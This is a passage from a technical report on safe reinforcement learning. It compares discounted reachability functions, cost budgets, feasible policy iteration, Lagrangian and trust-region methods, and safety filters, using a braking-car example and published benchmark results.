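### Why not set γ close to 1

The last column of the table gives the opposing pressure. A trained network G never satisfies the recursion exactly. Suppose that at every state its output differs by at most e from the right-hand side computed with its own values, and let D be the largest distance between G and the true discounted function F. One application of the recursion changes G by at most e and brings it within γD of F, so:

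D ≤ e + γD, and therefore D ≤ e/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 m in the recursion can become an error of 1 m in F. This happens if the network gives 1.3 instead of 0.3 for the stationary car 0.3 m past the obstacle. The right-hand side of the recursion is then 0.003 + 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.29, only 1 cm from the network's output. For a car that has stopped safely half a metre short, the same 1 m error turns −0.5 into +0.5.

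Those are overestimates, which exclude safe states. Underestimates stay smaller for this car, because h limits how far the estimate can fall once the car has stopped. Underestimates of 1 cm at each state from the start to the standstill add up to about 10 cm at the start. That is enough to turn the correct +0.085 into −0.02, so the doomed car passes as safe. On a machine whose worst moment lies hundreds of steps ahead, underestimates can also grow by nearly the full factor of 100.

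A common compromise is to start training with a low γ and then raise it, so that early learning is stable and the final function is more accurate. Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 when they ran Fisac's recursion for comparison. Under this schedule, the boundary for the car at 10 m/s would move from 3.72 m to 5.28 m. Raising γ reduces the bias but also weakens the protection against estimation errors.

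### Separating stability from accuracy

Chen and colleagues object that γ controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result, so improving one harms the other. Their λ-Reachability uses two parameters, λ and δ, each between 0 and 1. For each update, the program draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and takes the maximum h observed over those steps. With probability δⁿ, the maximum also includes the current estimate of F at the state reached after n steps. The method does not discount the observed values of h.

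Each update multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most the average of δⁿ. With λ = δ = 0.99 this average is about 0.5, so a recursion error of 1 cm can grow to only 2 cm. For the car at 5.2 m, the true value is 0.3. The new recursion's exact solution is 0.293, while that of Fisac's recursion at γ = 0.99 is 0.085. The new solution still never exceeds the true value, so any remaining bias is still on the unsafe side. This bias also depends on δ, and lowering δ to 0.5 reduces the car's value to 0.13.

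In experiments with a simulated humanoid robot on flat ground, the network marked 0.21% of unsafe states as safe with λ-Reachability and 49% with the discounted baseline. On rough terrain the shares were 6.5% and 60%, and with moving obstacles they were 6.1% and 60%. The gap was smaller on the physical robot, with 20% against 45% on flat ground and 31% against 72% with obstacles.

Most of this gap seems to come from looking many steps ahead in each update, rather than from discount bias. Looking further ahead passes information about a fall back to earlier states much faster. At λ = 0 the number of steps is always one, and the average target becomes (1 − δ)h + δ max{h, F(x')}, which is Fisac's recursion with δ in place of γ. This variant did about as badly as the baseline, with 47% on flat ground, compared with 32% at λ = 0.5 and 0.38% at λ = 0.95. The method needs recorded stretches of trajectory,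 and it has to cap n because recordings end. Long stretches also helped less on the real robot, where sensor noise made λ = 0.5 slightly better than 0.99 at recognising unsafe states on flat ground.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the problem by limiting the time horizon. Over a fixed number of steps, a program can compute the maximum backwards from the last step, so it needs no contraction and therefore no discount factor. The result covers only those steps, which is enough for a car braking fully from 10 m/s because it stops within ten steps. In general, though, a designer would have to know how late a violation can occur.

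### Discounting without changing the sign

Another way out is to multiply h by a weight that shrinks over time. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* follows this route in continuous time. In discrete steps and with the signs used here, its function is the supremum of γᵗh(xₜ), with the recursion:

F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x')}

F is positive exactly when the trajectory breaks the limit at some point, because the weights γᵗ are all positive and cannot turn a violation into a safe value. The factor γ in front of F(x') makes the operator a contraction. For the car at 5.2 m, the function equals 0.271 with γ = 0.99 and 0.180 with γ = 0.95, so both settings correctly classify the car as unsafe. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* proves a similar result for tasks in which the machine must also reach a target. Its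 discounted function identifies exactly the states from which the task is possible.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* lists the same recursion, for an h that is never negative, as the older of two discounted forms, and reports that Fisac's form converges faster. Clipping h at zero also fixes Fisac's recursion, because safe states then have no negative values to offset the crash. The car's value becomes 0.273 with γ = 0.99 and 0.186 with γ = 0.95. The survey notes that the two forms are identical when h is a yes/no signal. Both then equal the constraint decay function, since they give 1 at a violation and γF(x') everywhere else.

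A designer can have the exact boundary at any γ below 1, but only with a function that is flat over the whole safe set and so doesn't show the safety margin. If a trajectory stays safe forever, the weights γᵗ shrink every negative h towards zero, so the supremum is zero however far the car stays from the obstacle. Clipping removes the margin directly. In use, a program has to detect the flat region from a network's imprecise output.

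### Accepting values slightly above zero

In practice the program accepts a state if F(x) ≤ ε for some small positive ε. Under the constraint decay function F = γᴺ, this admits every state whose first violation is at least ln ε / ln γ steps away. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 229 steps, or 23 seconds at 0.1 s per step. Even if F were learned perfectly, the program would therefore accept a state from which the machine is certain to fail in 23 seconds.

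The cost value function is stricter for permanent violations, but only if the network is accurate enough. A violation that begins after N steps and never ends has the value γᴺ/(1 − γ), or 100 × 0.99ᴺ, which falls to 0.1 only after about 687 steps, or 69 seconds. A violation that lasts a single step has the value γᴺ and still passes after 229 steps. The function ranges up to 100, so an ε of 0.1 requires an accuracy of one part in a thousand. If the network is accurate only to a tenth of that range, ε has to be 10, and a permanent violation also passes after 229 steps.

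The exact threshold hardly matters for the braking car. At 10 m/s under full braking, a crash comes within ten steps or not at all, so the decay function is either zero or at least 0.904, and any threshold between those values separates the two cases. The threshold matters more for dangers that develop slowly. A drone with 30 seconds of charge left, whose nearest landing place is 40 seconds away, cannot land in time under any policy. Yet its decay value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so its state counts as safe. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the limit from 229 steps to about 2,301 and excludes the drone, but it also increases the range of the cost value function to 1,000 and allows recursion errors to grow a thousandfold.

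*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller for a vision-based racing task that uses such a tolerance to decide whether the task policy or the safety policy drives. The survey itself argues against tolerances that need tuning for each environment.

Reversing the signal makes the threshold conservative. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that is positive when the machine reaches a known safe base set before any failure. The value is β^τ for a trajectory that arrives after τ steps, where β is the discount factor, and zero for one that fails first. If the base set is a standstill short of the obstacle, the car at 6 m gets 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and the car at 5.2 m gets 0. Accepting only values above 0.1 admits no machine that fails, but it excludes machines that would arrive safely after more than 229 steps. The designer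 also needs a base set that is already known to be safe.

### Budgets for expected cost

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning were designed for a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that limits the expected discounted cost over a trajectory:

E[c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …] ≤ b

The budget b has the same effect as ε. If nothing is random and the machine always starts in the same state, the left side is the cost value function at that state. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.1 therefore permits a permanent violation after about 687 steps, and a budget of 10 permits one after about 229.

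Constraining the expected cost adds a second kind of slack, because many good runs can offset a few bad ones. A crash from 5.2 m has a cost of 91.4, so a budget of 0.1 allows one such crash in 914 runs if the others all have zero cost.

With a budget of b, the probability of a violation at or before step H is still at most b/γᴴ, because any such violation adds at least γᴴ to the sum. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limits the chance of a violation within the first 100 steps to about 27%. From step 230 on, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

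A budget of zero would rule out all of these violations, but it makes training hard. Many algorithms put a penalty weight on the cost, raising the weight when the policy's cost is above the budget and lowering it when the cost is below. The cost can't be less than zero, so with a budget of zero the weight can never come down.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, enforces the budget on each individual run. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, so the policy can see how much it may still spend. The budget starts at z = b, and each step updates it:

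z' = (z − c(x))/γ

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the current step, because a cost that is weighted by γ when measured from the start counts in full when it is incurred. The cumulative limit then becomes a requirement on every state, z ≥ 0, which is the kind of constraint the rest of this field deals with.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) classes the method under constraints that hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Good runs can no longer offset a bad one, so with b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the policy may not crash from 5.2 m on any run. Late violations remain possible because the remaining budget z grows by a factor of 1/0.99 at every step without a violation. By step 230 it exceeds 1, enough to allow one violation, and by step 688 it exceeds 100, enough to allow a permanent one. Only b =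 0 rules out late violations, because a zero budget stays at zero.

Later authors disagree about how strong the guarantee is. Rao and colleagues group state augmentation with methods that limit only expected cumulative cost and so give only probabilistic safety. Wachi and colleagues state the constraint formally and treat it as a separate problem from limiting expected cost. Their account describes the aim of Sauté RL more carefully, but Rao's may be closer to what a partly trained policy achieves.

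### Limiting the expected maximum

State-wise constrained policy optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the expected maximum cost along a trajectory rather than the sum of costs. As with the reachability function, a violation counts the same whether it comes at step 9 or step 900. The maximum can still be learned as a sum if the state also includes the highest cost so far and each step adds only the amount by which it raises that maximum.

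With a yes/no cost, the largest cost of a run is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A limit of 0.1 allows one run in ten to violate the constraint at some point. With a graded cost such as max{h, 0}, the limit applies to the average across runs of each run's worst overshoot. An average of 10 cm may mean that every car ends 10 cm past the obstacle, or that nine cars stop in time and the tenth ends a metre past it. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as state-wise constraint satisfaction "in expectation".

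Wachi and colleagues classify the method under a weaker constraint, which limits the expected cost at each time step separately. A limit on the expected maximum cost implies the same limit at every step, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if each of 100 runs contains one violation, and every violation falls on a different step, the expected cost at any single step is only 0.01, but the expected maximum is 1. Wachi and colleagues describe both Sauté RL and state-wise constrained policy optimisation as safe after training has converged, but not during training.

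## Learning the safety function together with the policy

Each function F described so far belongs to one fixed policy. Training changes the policy and its safe set, so a program has to learn F and the policy together. It must also decide at each state whether to improve reward or safety. *Feasible Policy Iteration*, which Yang and colleagues first published in 2023, makes this decision by splitting the states into two regions. The main alternatives penalize violations or limit how much each update may change the policy.

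### One round on the braking car

Policy iteration is a basic scheme of reinforcement learning. It computes the value V of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best according to V, and repeats. The safe version has three steps per round:

1. Policy evaluation solves V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γV(x') for the current policy.
2. Region identification solves the recursion for F, such as that of the constraint decay function, for the same policy. The states with F(x) ≤ 0 are the policy's current safe set.
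3. Region-wise improvement changes the policy. Inside the safe set, it picks the action u with the largest r(x, u) + γV(x'), but only among actions whose next state x' is still in the set. Outside the set, it ignores reward and picks the action with the smallest F(x').

Suppose the braking car can only coast, brake at half force or brake fully, and the first policy always brakes at half force. Under this policy, the car needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the improvement step rates the three actions as follows.

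| Distance at 10 m/s | In the half-force safe set? | Coast | Half force | Full force | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | yes | −451 | −455 | −510 | coast |
| 11 m | yes | leaves the set | −455 | −510 | half force |
| 8 m | no | crash in 10 steps | crash in 11 steps | crash in 12 steps | full force |

These ratings assume that the car returns to half force after the first action. At 11 m, coasting would take the car to 10 m, which is too close for it to stop at half force. Full braking could still stop it from there, but the step counts an action as safe only if the current policy would keep the car safe afterward.

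At 8 m the new policy brakes fully for three steps, which brings the car to 5.3 m at 7 m/s. Braking at half force from there stops the car in 5.25 m, so the car that used to crash is now safe. Its reward gets worse, from −455 to about −615, because outside the old safe set the policy update trades reward for safety.

The decay function sometimes gives all actions the same value. For example, at 5.5 m and 10 m/s, the car crashes after seven steps whichever action it takes first. If the program breaks such ties in favour of harder braking, the new policy's safe set is maximal after one round. Otherwise, reaching the maximal set may take more rounds.

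### Why the safe set never shrinks

Yang and colleagues prove that from one round to the next, F does not increase at any state and V does not decrease at any state inside the old safe set. The proof uses the operator Rπ from the recursion for F and assumes that the program clips F at zero, so that F = 0 throughout the safe set.

Call the old policy π and the new one π'. Applying the new policy's operator once to the old function cannot increase it. Outside the safe set, the new action has the lowest F at the next state. Inside the set, F is zero, and the new action leads to another state where F is zero. This is why the reward step may not leave the set. Since the operator is monotonic, applying it again gives another function that is no larger than the last:

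Fπ ≥ Rπ'Fπ ≥ Rπ'Rπ'Fπ ≥ …

The contraction property makes this sequence converge to the new policy's function, so Fπ' ≤ Fπ at every state. Any state where Fπ was zero also has Fπ' = 0, so the safe set can grow but not shrink.

Within the old policy's safe set, the new policy's reward is at least as high as the old policy's. The old action keeps the system in this set, so it is one of the permitted choices, and the new action must score at least as well. The new policy also never leaves the set, so repeating the comparison along its trajectory gives Vπ' ≥ Vπ there. The lower reward at 8 m is consistent with this result because that state is outside the set.

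A second theorem gives the speed of convergence. After k rounds, starting from a policy π₀:

max |Fπₖ − F*| ≤ γᵏ max |Fπ₀ − F*|

For the constraint decay function, F* is zero in the maximal safe set and the initial error is at most 1, so after k rounds F = γᴺ is at most γᵏ and N is at least k. After 100 rounds, the policy therefore keeps the machine safe for at least 100 steps, or 10 seconds for the car, from every state where lasting safety is possible. This is a worst-case bound, and the car can stay safe for much longer.

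V converges at the same rate, but towards the best value that policies can achieve while staying in the first policy's safe set. Any later policy can serve as a new starting point for the theorem, so this best value improves as the safe set grows. The first policy's safe set may be empty, in which case the program at first only reduces F and begins to improve reward as soon as some states become safe.

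The theorems assume finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. They also require the program to solve both recursions exactly in every round and choose the best action at each state separately. A table can meet these conditions if the car's distances and speeds come from a finite list.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

For continuous states, Yang and colleagues combine the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a randomised policy and pays a small bonus for randomness. They call the result FPI-SAC. One network, G(x, u), learns the constraint decay function with the action as an extra input. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

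L_G = −E[y log G(x, u) + (1 − y) log(1 − G(x, u))]

y = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γḠ(x', u')

Here u' is the policy's next action, and Ḡ is a copy of G that is updated slowly to keep the target y from changing too fast. The paper defines G as F at the next state, but this target gives F at the current state when the first action is u. Where there is no violation, the two differ only by a factor of γ.

Two more networks, Q₁ and Q₂, estimate the reward value of an action. Each minimises a squared error:

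L_Q = E[(Q(x, u) − y_Q)²]

y_Q = r + γ(min Q̄(x', u') − α log π(u'|x'))

The minimum runs over slowly updated copies of the two networks, which counters overestimation, and α sets the size of the randomness bonus. The policy network has a separate loss for each region, divided by a threshold p = 0.1:

Inside, where G(x, u) < p: E[α log π(u|x) − min Q(x, u) − (1/t) log(p − G(x, u))]

Outside: E[G(x, u)]

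The last term inside the region is a logarithmic barrier, which rises without limit as G approaches p. At t = 1 it is 2.3 where G = 0 and 4.6 where G = 0.09. Training raises t by 10% every 10,000 updates, so the barrier gradually weakens everywhere except very close to the threshold, and the policy can use more of the region.

The barrier is meant to keep the safe set growing, because its intermediate solutions satisfy the constraint for every t. They do so if G is correct and no update jumps over the threshold, but training guarantees neither. The states and actions are continuous, and gradient steps replace the exact solutions. The same parameters also control the actions in all states, so an update that improves reward far from the obstacle can weaken the braking close to it. As the previous section showed, a threshold of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 also allows a failure that is certain to happen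 229 steps later. The theorems cover only the table version, and the evidence for the network version is experimental.

### Where zero violations held

Yang and colleagues tested FPI-SAC on four control tasks with few state variables: following another car at a set distance (ACC), keeping a car in its lane, swinging a pendulum upright within an angle limit, and flying a simulated quadrotor around a circle within a height limit. Test runs started from a grid of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The results are averages over three training runs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of episodes with a violation. The second is the return, scaled so that a predictive controller with a long horizon scores 0 and a random policy scores −1.

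| Method | ACC | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0 / −0.01 | 0 / −0.25 | 0 / −0.10 | 0 / −0.03 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0 / −0.20 | 0 / −0.22 | 0 / −0.59 | 8.9 / −5.81 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 / −1.54 | 8.7 / −0.36 | 2.9 / −0.62 | 100 / −94.34 |
| SAC with a hand-made barrier function | 4.2 / −0.07 | 0 / −3.84 | 8.7 / −1.34 | 31.1 / −28.43 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2 / 0.17 | 100 / −17.56 | 0 / −0.04 | 0 / −0.06 |

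The limits made a difference, because a predictive controller that ignored them broke them in 17% to 100% of episodes. Only FPI-SAC avoided violations on all four tasks. Constrained policy optimisation had a slightly better return on the pendulum, and SAC with a multiplier had a slightly better return at lane keeping, both without violations.

The claim of "strictly zero" violations rests on a small test. The published percentages fit grids of 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, which would make between 45 and 72 episodes per task across the three training runs. The test would miss a small region of unsafe states between two grid points. The intermediate results do agree with the theory, since the learned safe set grew during training on all four tasks and approached the maximal one.

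FPI-SAC reached only "near-zero" violations on four robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a common benchmark. In these tasks, a point-like robot or a car must reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. Constrained policy optimisation was highly unsafe on three of the tasks, and SAC with a multiplier was highly unsafe on two.

### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods add the constraint to the objective with the penalty weight from the previous section, which rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while it stays below it. This weight, known as a multiplier and written λ, acts as a price on violations. A limit on average cost needs only one multiplier. In their *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* of 2022, Yu and colleagues require F(x) ≤ 0 at every state separately, so they train a network λ(x) that sets a price for each state. The policy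 tries to minimise the following quantity over the starting states, while the multiplier network tries to maximise it:

E[−V(x) + λ(x)F(x)]

F is the reachability function. From a state outside the maximal safe set, no policy can bring F down to zero, so the multiplier there keeps rising until it hits a large cap. Reward then has little influence, and the policy mainly reduces F. At a state inside the set, the multiplier can settle at a finite value, and reward still influences the policy. The multiplier thus separates the two kinds of state without requiring the set to be computed first. The paper proves that, as the cap goes to infinity, the solution is the policy that maximises reward subject to safety inside the maximal safe set and minimises F outside it.

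The networks must learn at different speeds. The estimates of V and F learn fastest, to keep up with the policy, and the multiplier learns slowest. In the quadrotor experiment, the initial learning rates were 10⁻⁴ for the two estimates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, the slow multiplier retains information about whether any policy during training kept a given state safe.

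Yu and colleagues prove that this scheme converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, smooth networks, and a policy that is safe from every starting state in the maximal safe set. It also requires learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. Yu and colleagues note in the appendix that these assumptions do not all hold in practice. The tasks are continuous, it is an open question whether neural networks are smooth enough, and no finite training run has learning rates that add up to infinity. Of the conditions on the learning rates, the implementation keeps only their order from fastest to slowest. It also learns F with Fisac's discounted recursion at γ = 0.99, which is biased towards accepting unsafe states.

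In experiments with a simple moving mass with limited acceleration, the learned safe set closely matched a numerical solution. In the quadrotor task, the reference circle extended above and below the permitted height band. The trained policy followed the circle inside the band without violations. A controller based on a hand-designed barrier function was also safe, but it only moved horizontally. Using a multiplier on the ordinary sum of costs gave higher returns but frequent violations. On Safety Gym tasks, where the robot observes its surroundings only through sensors, the method broke the limit least often of the methods tested.

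The usual objection is that multipliers oscillate. For example, suppose a vehicle earns a reward equal to its speed u, and the limit is u ≤ 1. The policy minimises −u + λ(u − 1), where λ is the multiplier, and the solution is u = 1 with λ = 1. If u and λ follow their gradients continuously, u changes at the rate 1 − λ, and λ changes at the rate u − 1. Starting from u = 1.5 and λ = 1, they circle the solution forever, and the speed swings between 0.5 and 1.5. The vehicle's average speed is at the limit, but it exceeds the limit half the time. A curved reward, such as the car's −a², damps the swings. Even so, λ starts to fall only after the policy has become safe, and by then λ may be too high.

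Yang and colleagues add that the method is slow in theory, because each change of the multiplier requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. They know of refinements that reduce the oscillation, but none that guarantees anything about the intermediate policies. Their clearest evidence comes from four small grid worlds, where tables replace the networks and there are no approximation errors. The region-wise method quickly reached zero violations and the best return in all four, while the Lagrangian version was slower and oscillated strongly. They differ because the region-wise method discards an action as soon as F marks it as unsafe, whereas the Lagrangian version discards it only once the penalty outweighs the action's reward.

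Those tests did not include the method of Yu and colleagues, so they are stronger evidence against multipliers in general than against using a separate multiplier for each state. Some later methods combine the two ideas. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns whether the system can stay safe from each state and uses that estimate to choose the objective, but it keeps a multiplier for the states from which the system can stay safe.

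### Limiting each change to the policy

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches a small region around the old policy, called the trust region, for the best new policy. It replaces the constraint on expected cost with a linear approximation and solves for the update directly. In theory, each update has a lower bound on performance and an upper bound on constraint violations.

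The difficulty comes early in training. For example, if the half-force policy always starts 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it crashes in the eleventh step and stays past the obstacle, for a discounted cost of about 90 with γ = 0.99. If the limit is 0.1 and the trust region allows the cost to fall only to 85, no policy in the region satisfies the constraint. The algorithm then falls back on reducing the cost alone, which is the problem with fixed constraints described in the first section. The method of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because its constraint is to stay in the current policy's safe set, which the current policy already does.

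A separate comparison comes from *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), which introduces a competing method, cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO). Its safety function is a graded version of the constraint decay function:

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) F(x')

The signal s(x) is zero at a state that satisfies the constraints and approaches 1 as the violation grows. If s jumps to 1 at any violation, F becomes γᴺ again. The method computes one direction of change that would improve reward and another that would reduce F. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then adds what remains. With exact gradients and a small enough step, this update provably improves both reward and safety.

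This guarantee is weaker than the one for feasible policy iteration because it applies only to the average of F over the starting states. The average can fall even if one state drops out of the safe set.

The comparison uses four navigation tasks with a point robot, a car, a four-legged robot and a racing car. The table gives the average episode violation rate in percent and the return over the last tenth of training, with five training runs per method. Feasible region iteration, a relative of feasible policy iteration, also uses the constraint decay function.

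| Method | Point | Car | Four-legged | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 26.1 / 17.7 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 46.5 / 19.3 | 48.5 / 25.8 | 3.3 / 21.9 | 17.6 / 3.3 |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8 / 18.1 | 6.6 / 30.7 | 8.3 / 10.1 | 83.6 / 25.9 |
| CCPO | 4.9 / 23.7 | 0.5 / 28.6 | 0.3 / 25.1 | 4.5 / 13.9 |

On the first two tasks, both methods that learn a safety function had far fewer violations than the two older methods. Learning one did not help reliably, though, because feasible region iteration failed on the racing car, and its returns for the point robot and the four-legged robot varied widely between training runs. No method reached zero violations on any task. The results favour the method whose inventors ran the tests, and the table does not include feasible policy iteration itself.

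The same paper tests an emergency-braking car much like the one in this report, from 15 starting states. After 1,600 updates with the new method, the car stopped in time from all of them, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimisation was also safe from all 15 states, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO with a multiplier failed from at least one state. The problem has only two state variables, but the choice of policy update still made a large difference to both safety and cost.

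### Learning from failures

All these methods learn F from recorded steps, which have to include violations, either real or simulated with a model. For the constraint decay function, if c(x) = 0 at every recorded state, F = 0 everywhere satisfies the recursion F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x'). A network can then reach zero error while marking every state as safe, including that of a car 1 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The cost value function has the same problem. The reachability function does show how close the recorded trajectories came to the limit, but its values beyond them are still guesses.

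Failures in a simulator do no damage, so training can start from unsafe states. For the quadrotor, Yu and colleagues drew the starting height uniformly between 0.25 and 1.75 m, while the permitted band ran from 0.5 to 1.5 m, so about a third of the training episodes began in violation. A wide range of starting states also matters for their theory, which guarantees the maximal safe set only if the starting states cover it. They acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set, and that it aims for safety only after convergence.

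*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* notes that the safety signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. If the program also overwrites its oldest data, it may lose the failures that showed where the boundary is.

Each failure on a real machine may break something, so it matters which failures are necessary for learning. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) studies this question for a controller with a fixed preferred policy. At each state, the controller takes the permitted action closest to the one that policy would choose. The program has to learn which actions to permit.

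Their main theorem assumes that the permitted actions include the best safe choice, which is the safe action closest to the preferred one. The controller then behaves exactly as it would with the true limits if and only if it forbids the critical set, which contains every unsafe action at least as close to the preferred action as the best safe choice. Wrongly permitting any other unsafe action does no harm, because the controller never picks it.

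For the car 6 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, every deceleration of at least 5 m/s² is safe and every gentler one leads to a crash. If the preferred action is to coast, the best safe choice is to brake at 5 m/s², and the program has to forbid everything gentler. If the preferred action is to brake at 5 m/s², the critical set at this state is empty, so the program could wrongly permit coasting there and the car would still brake at 5 m/s².

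The learner therefore does not need to explore every unsafe action. It can follow its preferred policy within its current estimate of the permitted actions. As long as the estimate wrongly includes an action from the critical set, the learner keeps choosing such actions and collects the data that correct the mistake. Because it learns about these actions by taking them, some attempts end in failure.

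Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. In 20 episodes of at most ten steps, the learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the best safe choice by 2% of the action range on average and by 10% at most. Its estimate missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but the learner did not need those pairs. When the researchers replaced the preferred policy with random actions, every unsafe action mattered, and the estimate missed only 9% of the safe pairs.

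The theorem establishes what the program must learn but doesn't limit how often it fails while learning. It also assumes a fixed preferred policy, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing its policy. Once a car learns to brake later, it prefers actions that the old policy never took, so mistakes about their safety that used to be harmless can now cause a crash. An approximate model can help the program avoid some of these failures, and a later section covers exploration when that model is uncertain.

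## Applying the constraint while the controller runs

A learned F protects a machine only if the controller uses it to choose actions. The designer can impose F ≤ 0 using an F that describes either the policy the program is still optimising or an earlier, fixed policy.

### Constraining the new policy or relying on an old one

In the first way, the constraint is F_π(x) ≤ 0 at the current state x, where π is the policy being optimised. Later states need no separate constraints because F_π(x) already covers them. Yang and colleagues show that this problem has a solution exactly when x is in the maximal safe set. For the car 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, one policy that satisfies the constraint is to coast for two steps and then brake hard.

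F_π changes whenever π does, so the optimiser has no fixed function to look up. Programs usually estimate F_π from trajectories recorded under another policy, giving more weight to those the new policy would be likely to produce. The estimate becomes less accurate as the two policies differ more.

The second way uses the function F_k of a fixed policy π_k, for instance the one from the last training round, and constrains two states:

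F_k(x) ≤ 0 and F_k(x') ≤ 0

Checking an action takes one evaluation of a known function at the next state. A solution always exists at the following step too, because π_k supplies an action that keeps the machine in π_k's safe set. But the controller can never enter a state outside that set, even if another policy could keep the machine safe there.

Suppose π_k brakes the car at half force, which stops it from 10 m/s in 10.5 m. At 11 m from the obstacle, the next state is 10 m away, and half force can stop the car in that distance only from 9.75 m/s or less. The second form therefore requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s², and at 8 m it has no solution. The first form allows coasting at both distances. Feasible policy iteration reduces this difference during training by recomputing F_k in every round, but once training ends, the last policy determines the size of the set.

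### A filter between the policy and the machine

The second form works with any source of actions, including a policy that knows nothing about safety. A safety filter takes the proposed action u_p and solves a small problem at each step:

minimise |u − u_p|² over u, subject to F_k(f(x, u)) ≤ 0

If the proposed action keeps the next state in the certified set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that keeps the next state in the set. The filter needs either a model f to predict the next state or a network that takes the action as an input, like G in the previous section.

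*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces actions that fail the check. The machine stays safe forever if it starts in the fallback policy's invariant set, the fallback policy's actions always pass the check, and the filter rejects every action that fails. Here π_k is the fallback policy.

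The filter can also intervene by switching to the fallback. Wang and colleagues describe switching at the boundary as the least restrictive scheme in principle, but warn that it can make the controls chatter when the task policy keeps moving the system towards the boundary. The braking car shows this on a small scale when the policy always proposes coasting and the fallback is full braking. Starting 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the car coasts for two steps, brakes fully for five, releases the brakes for one step at 5 m/s, and then brakes fully until it stops at the obstacle. Choosing the safe action nearest to the proposed one avoids the release, but the braking still starts late and soon reaches its limit.

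### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A barrier function B makes the controller react earlier. In the discrete-time definition that Yang and colleagues use, B must be positive wherever the constraint fails, and every state must have an action that satisfies:

B(x') − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. The simplest choice multiplies B by a constant rate, also written α, which turns the inequality into B(x') ≤ (1 − α)B(x). Inside the set, B is negative and −B is the safety margin. With a rate of 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never becomes negative. A rate of 1 gives B(x') ≤ 0, which is the aggregate's condition.

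For the car, we can use the exact stopping distance under full braking minus the distance d as the function for both constraints. Between consecutive whole-number speeds, the stopping distance changes linearly, so it is 5 m at 9.5 m/s and 4.75 m at 9.25 m/s.

At 8 m and 10 m/s, the function equals −2.5. If the car coasts, the function's next value is −1.5, which the aggregate allows. The barrier requires the next value to be at most 0.9 × (−2.5) = −2.25. The next distance is 7 m whatever the car does, so the stopping distance may be at most 4.75 m. The speed must therefore fall to 9.25 m/s, which takes an acceleration of −7.5 m/s².

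At 6 m, the function equals −0.5 and the next distance is 5 m. The aggregate allows a stopping distance of 5 m, so it requires an acceleration of −5 m/s². The barrier allows 4.55 m, which corresponds to 9.05 m/s, so it requires −9.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the aggregate requires braking at distances below 6.5 m and the barrier at distances below 15.5 m. Both require −10 m/s² at 5.5 m, the edge of the maximal safe set.

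The next table shows two cars that start at 8 m, moving at 10 m/s. Their policies always propose coasting, and a filter applies the gentlest braking that its constraint allows.

| Step | Aggregate: distance, speed | Margin | Barrier: distance, speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m, 10 m/s | 2.5 m | 8 m, 10 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 1 | 7 m, 10 m/s | 1.5 m | 7 m, 9.25 m/s | 2.25 m |
| 2 | 6 m, 10 m/s | 0.5 m | 6.08 m, 8.5 m/s | 2.03 m |
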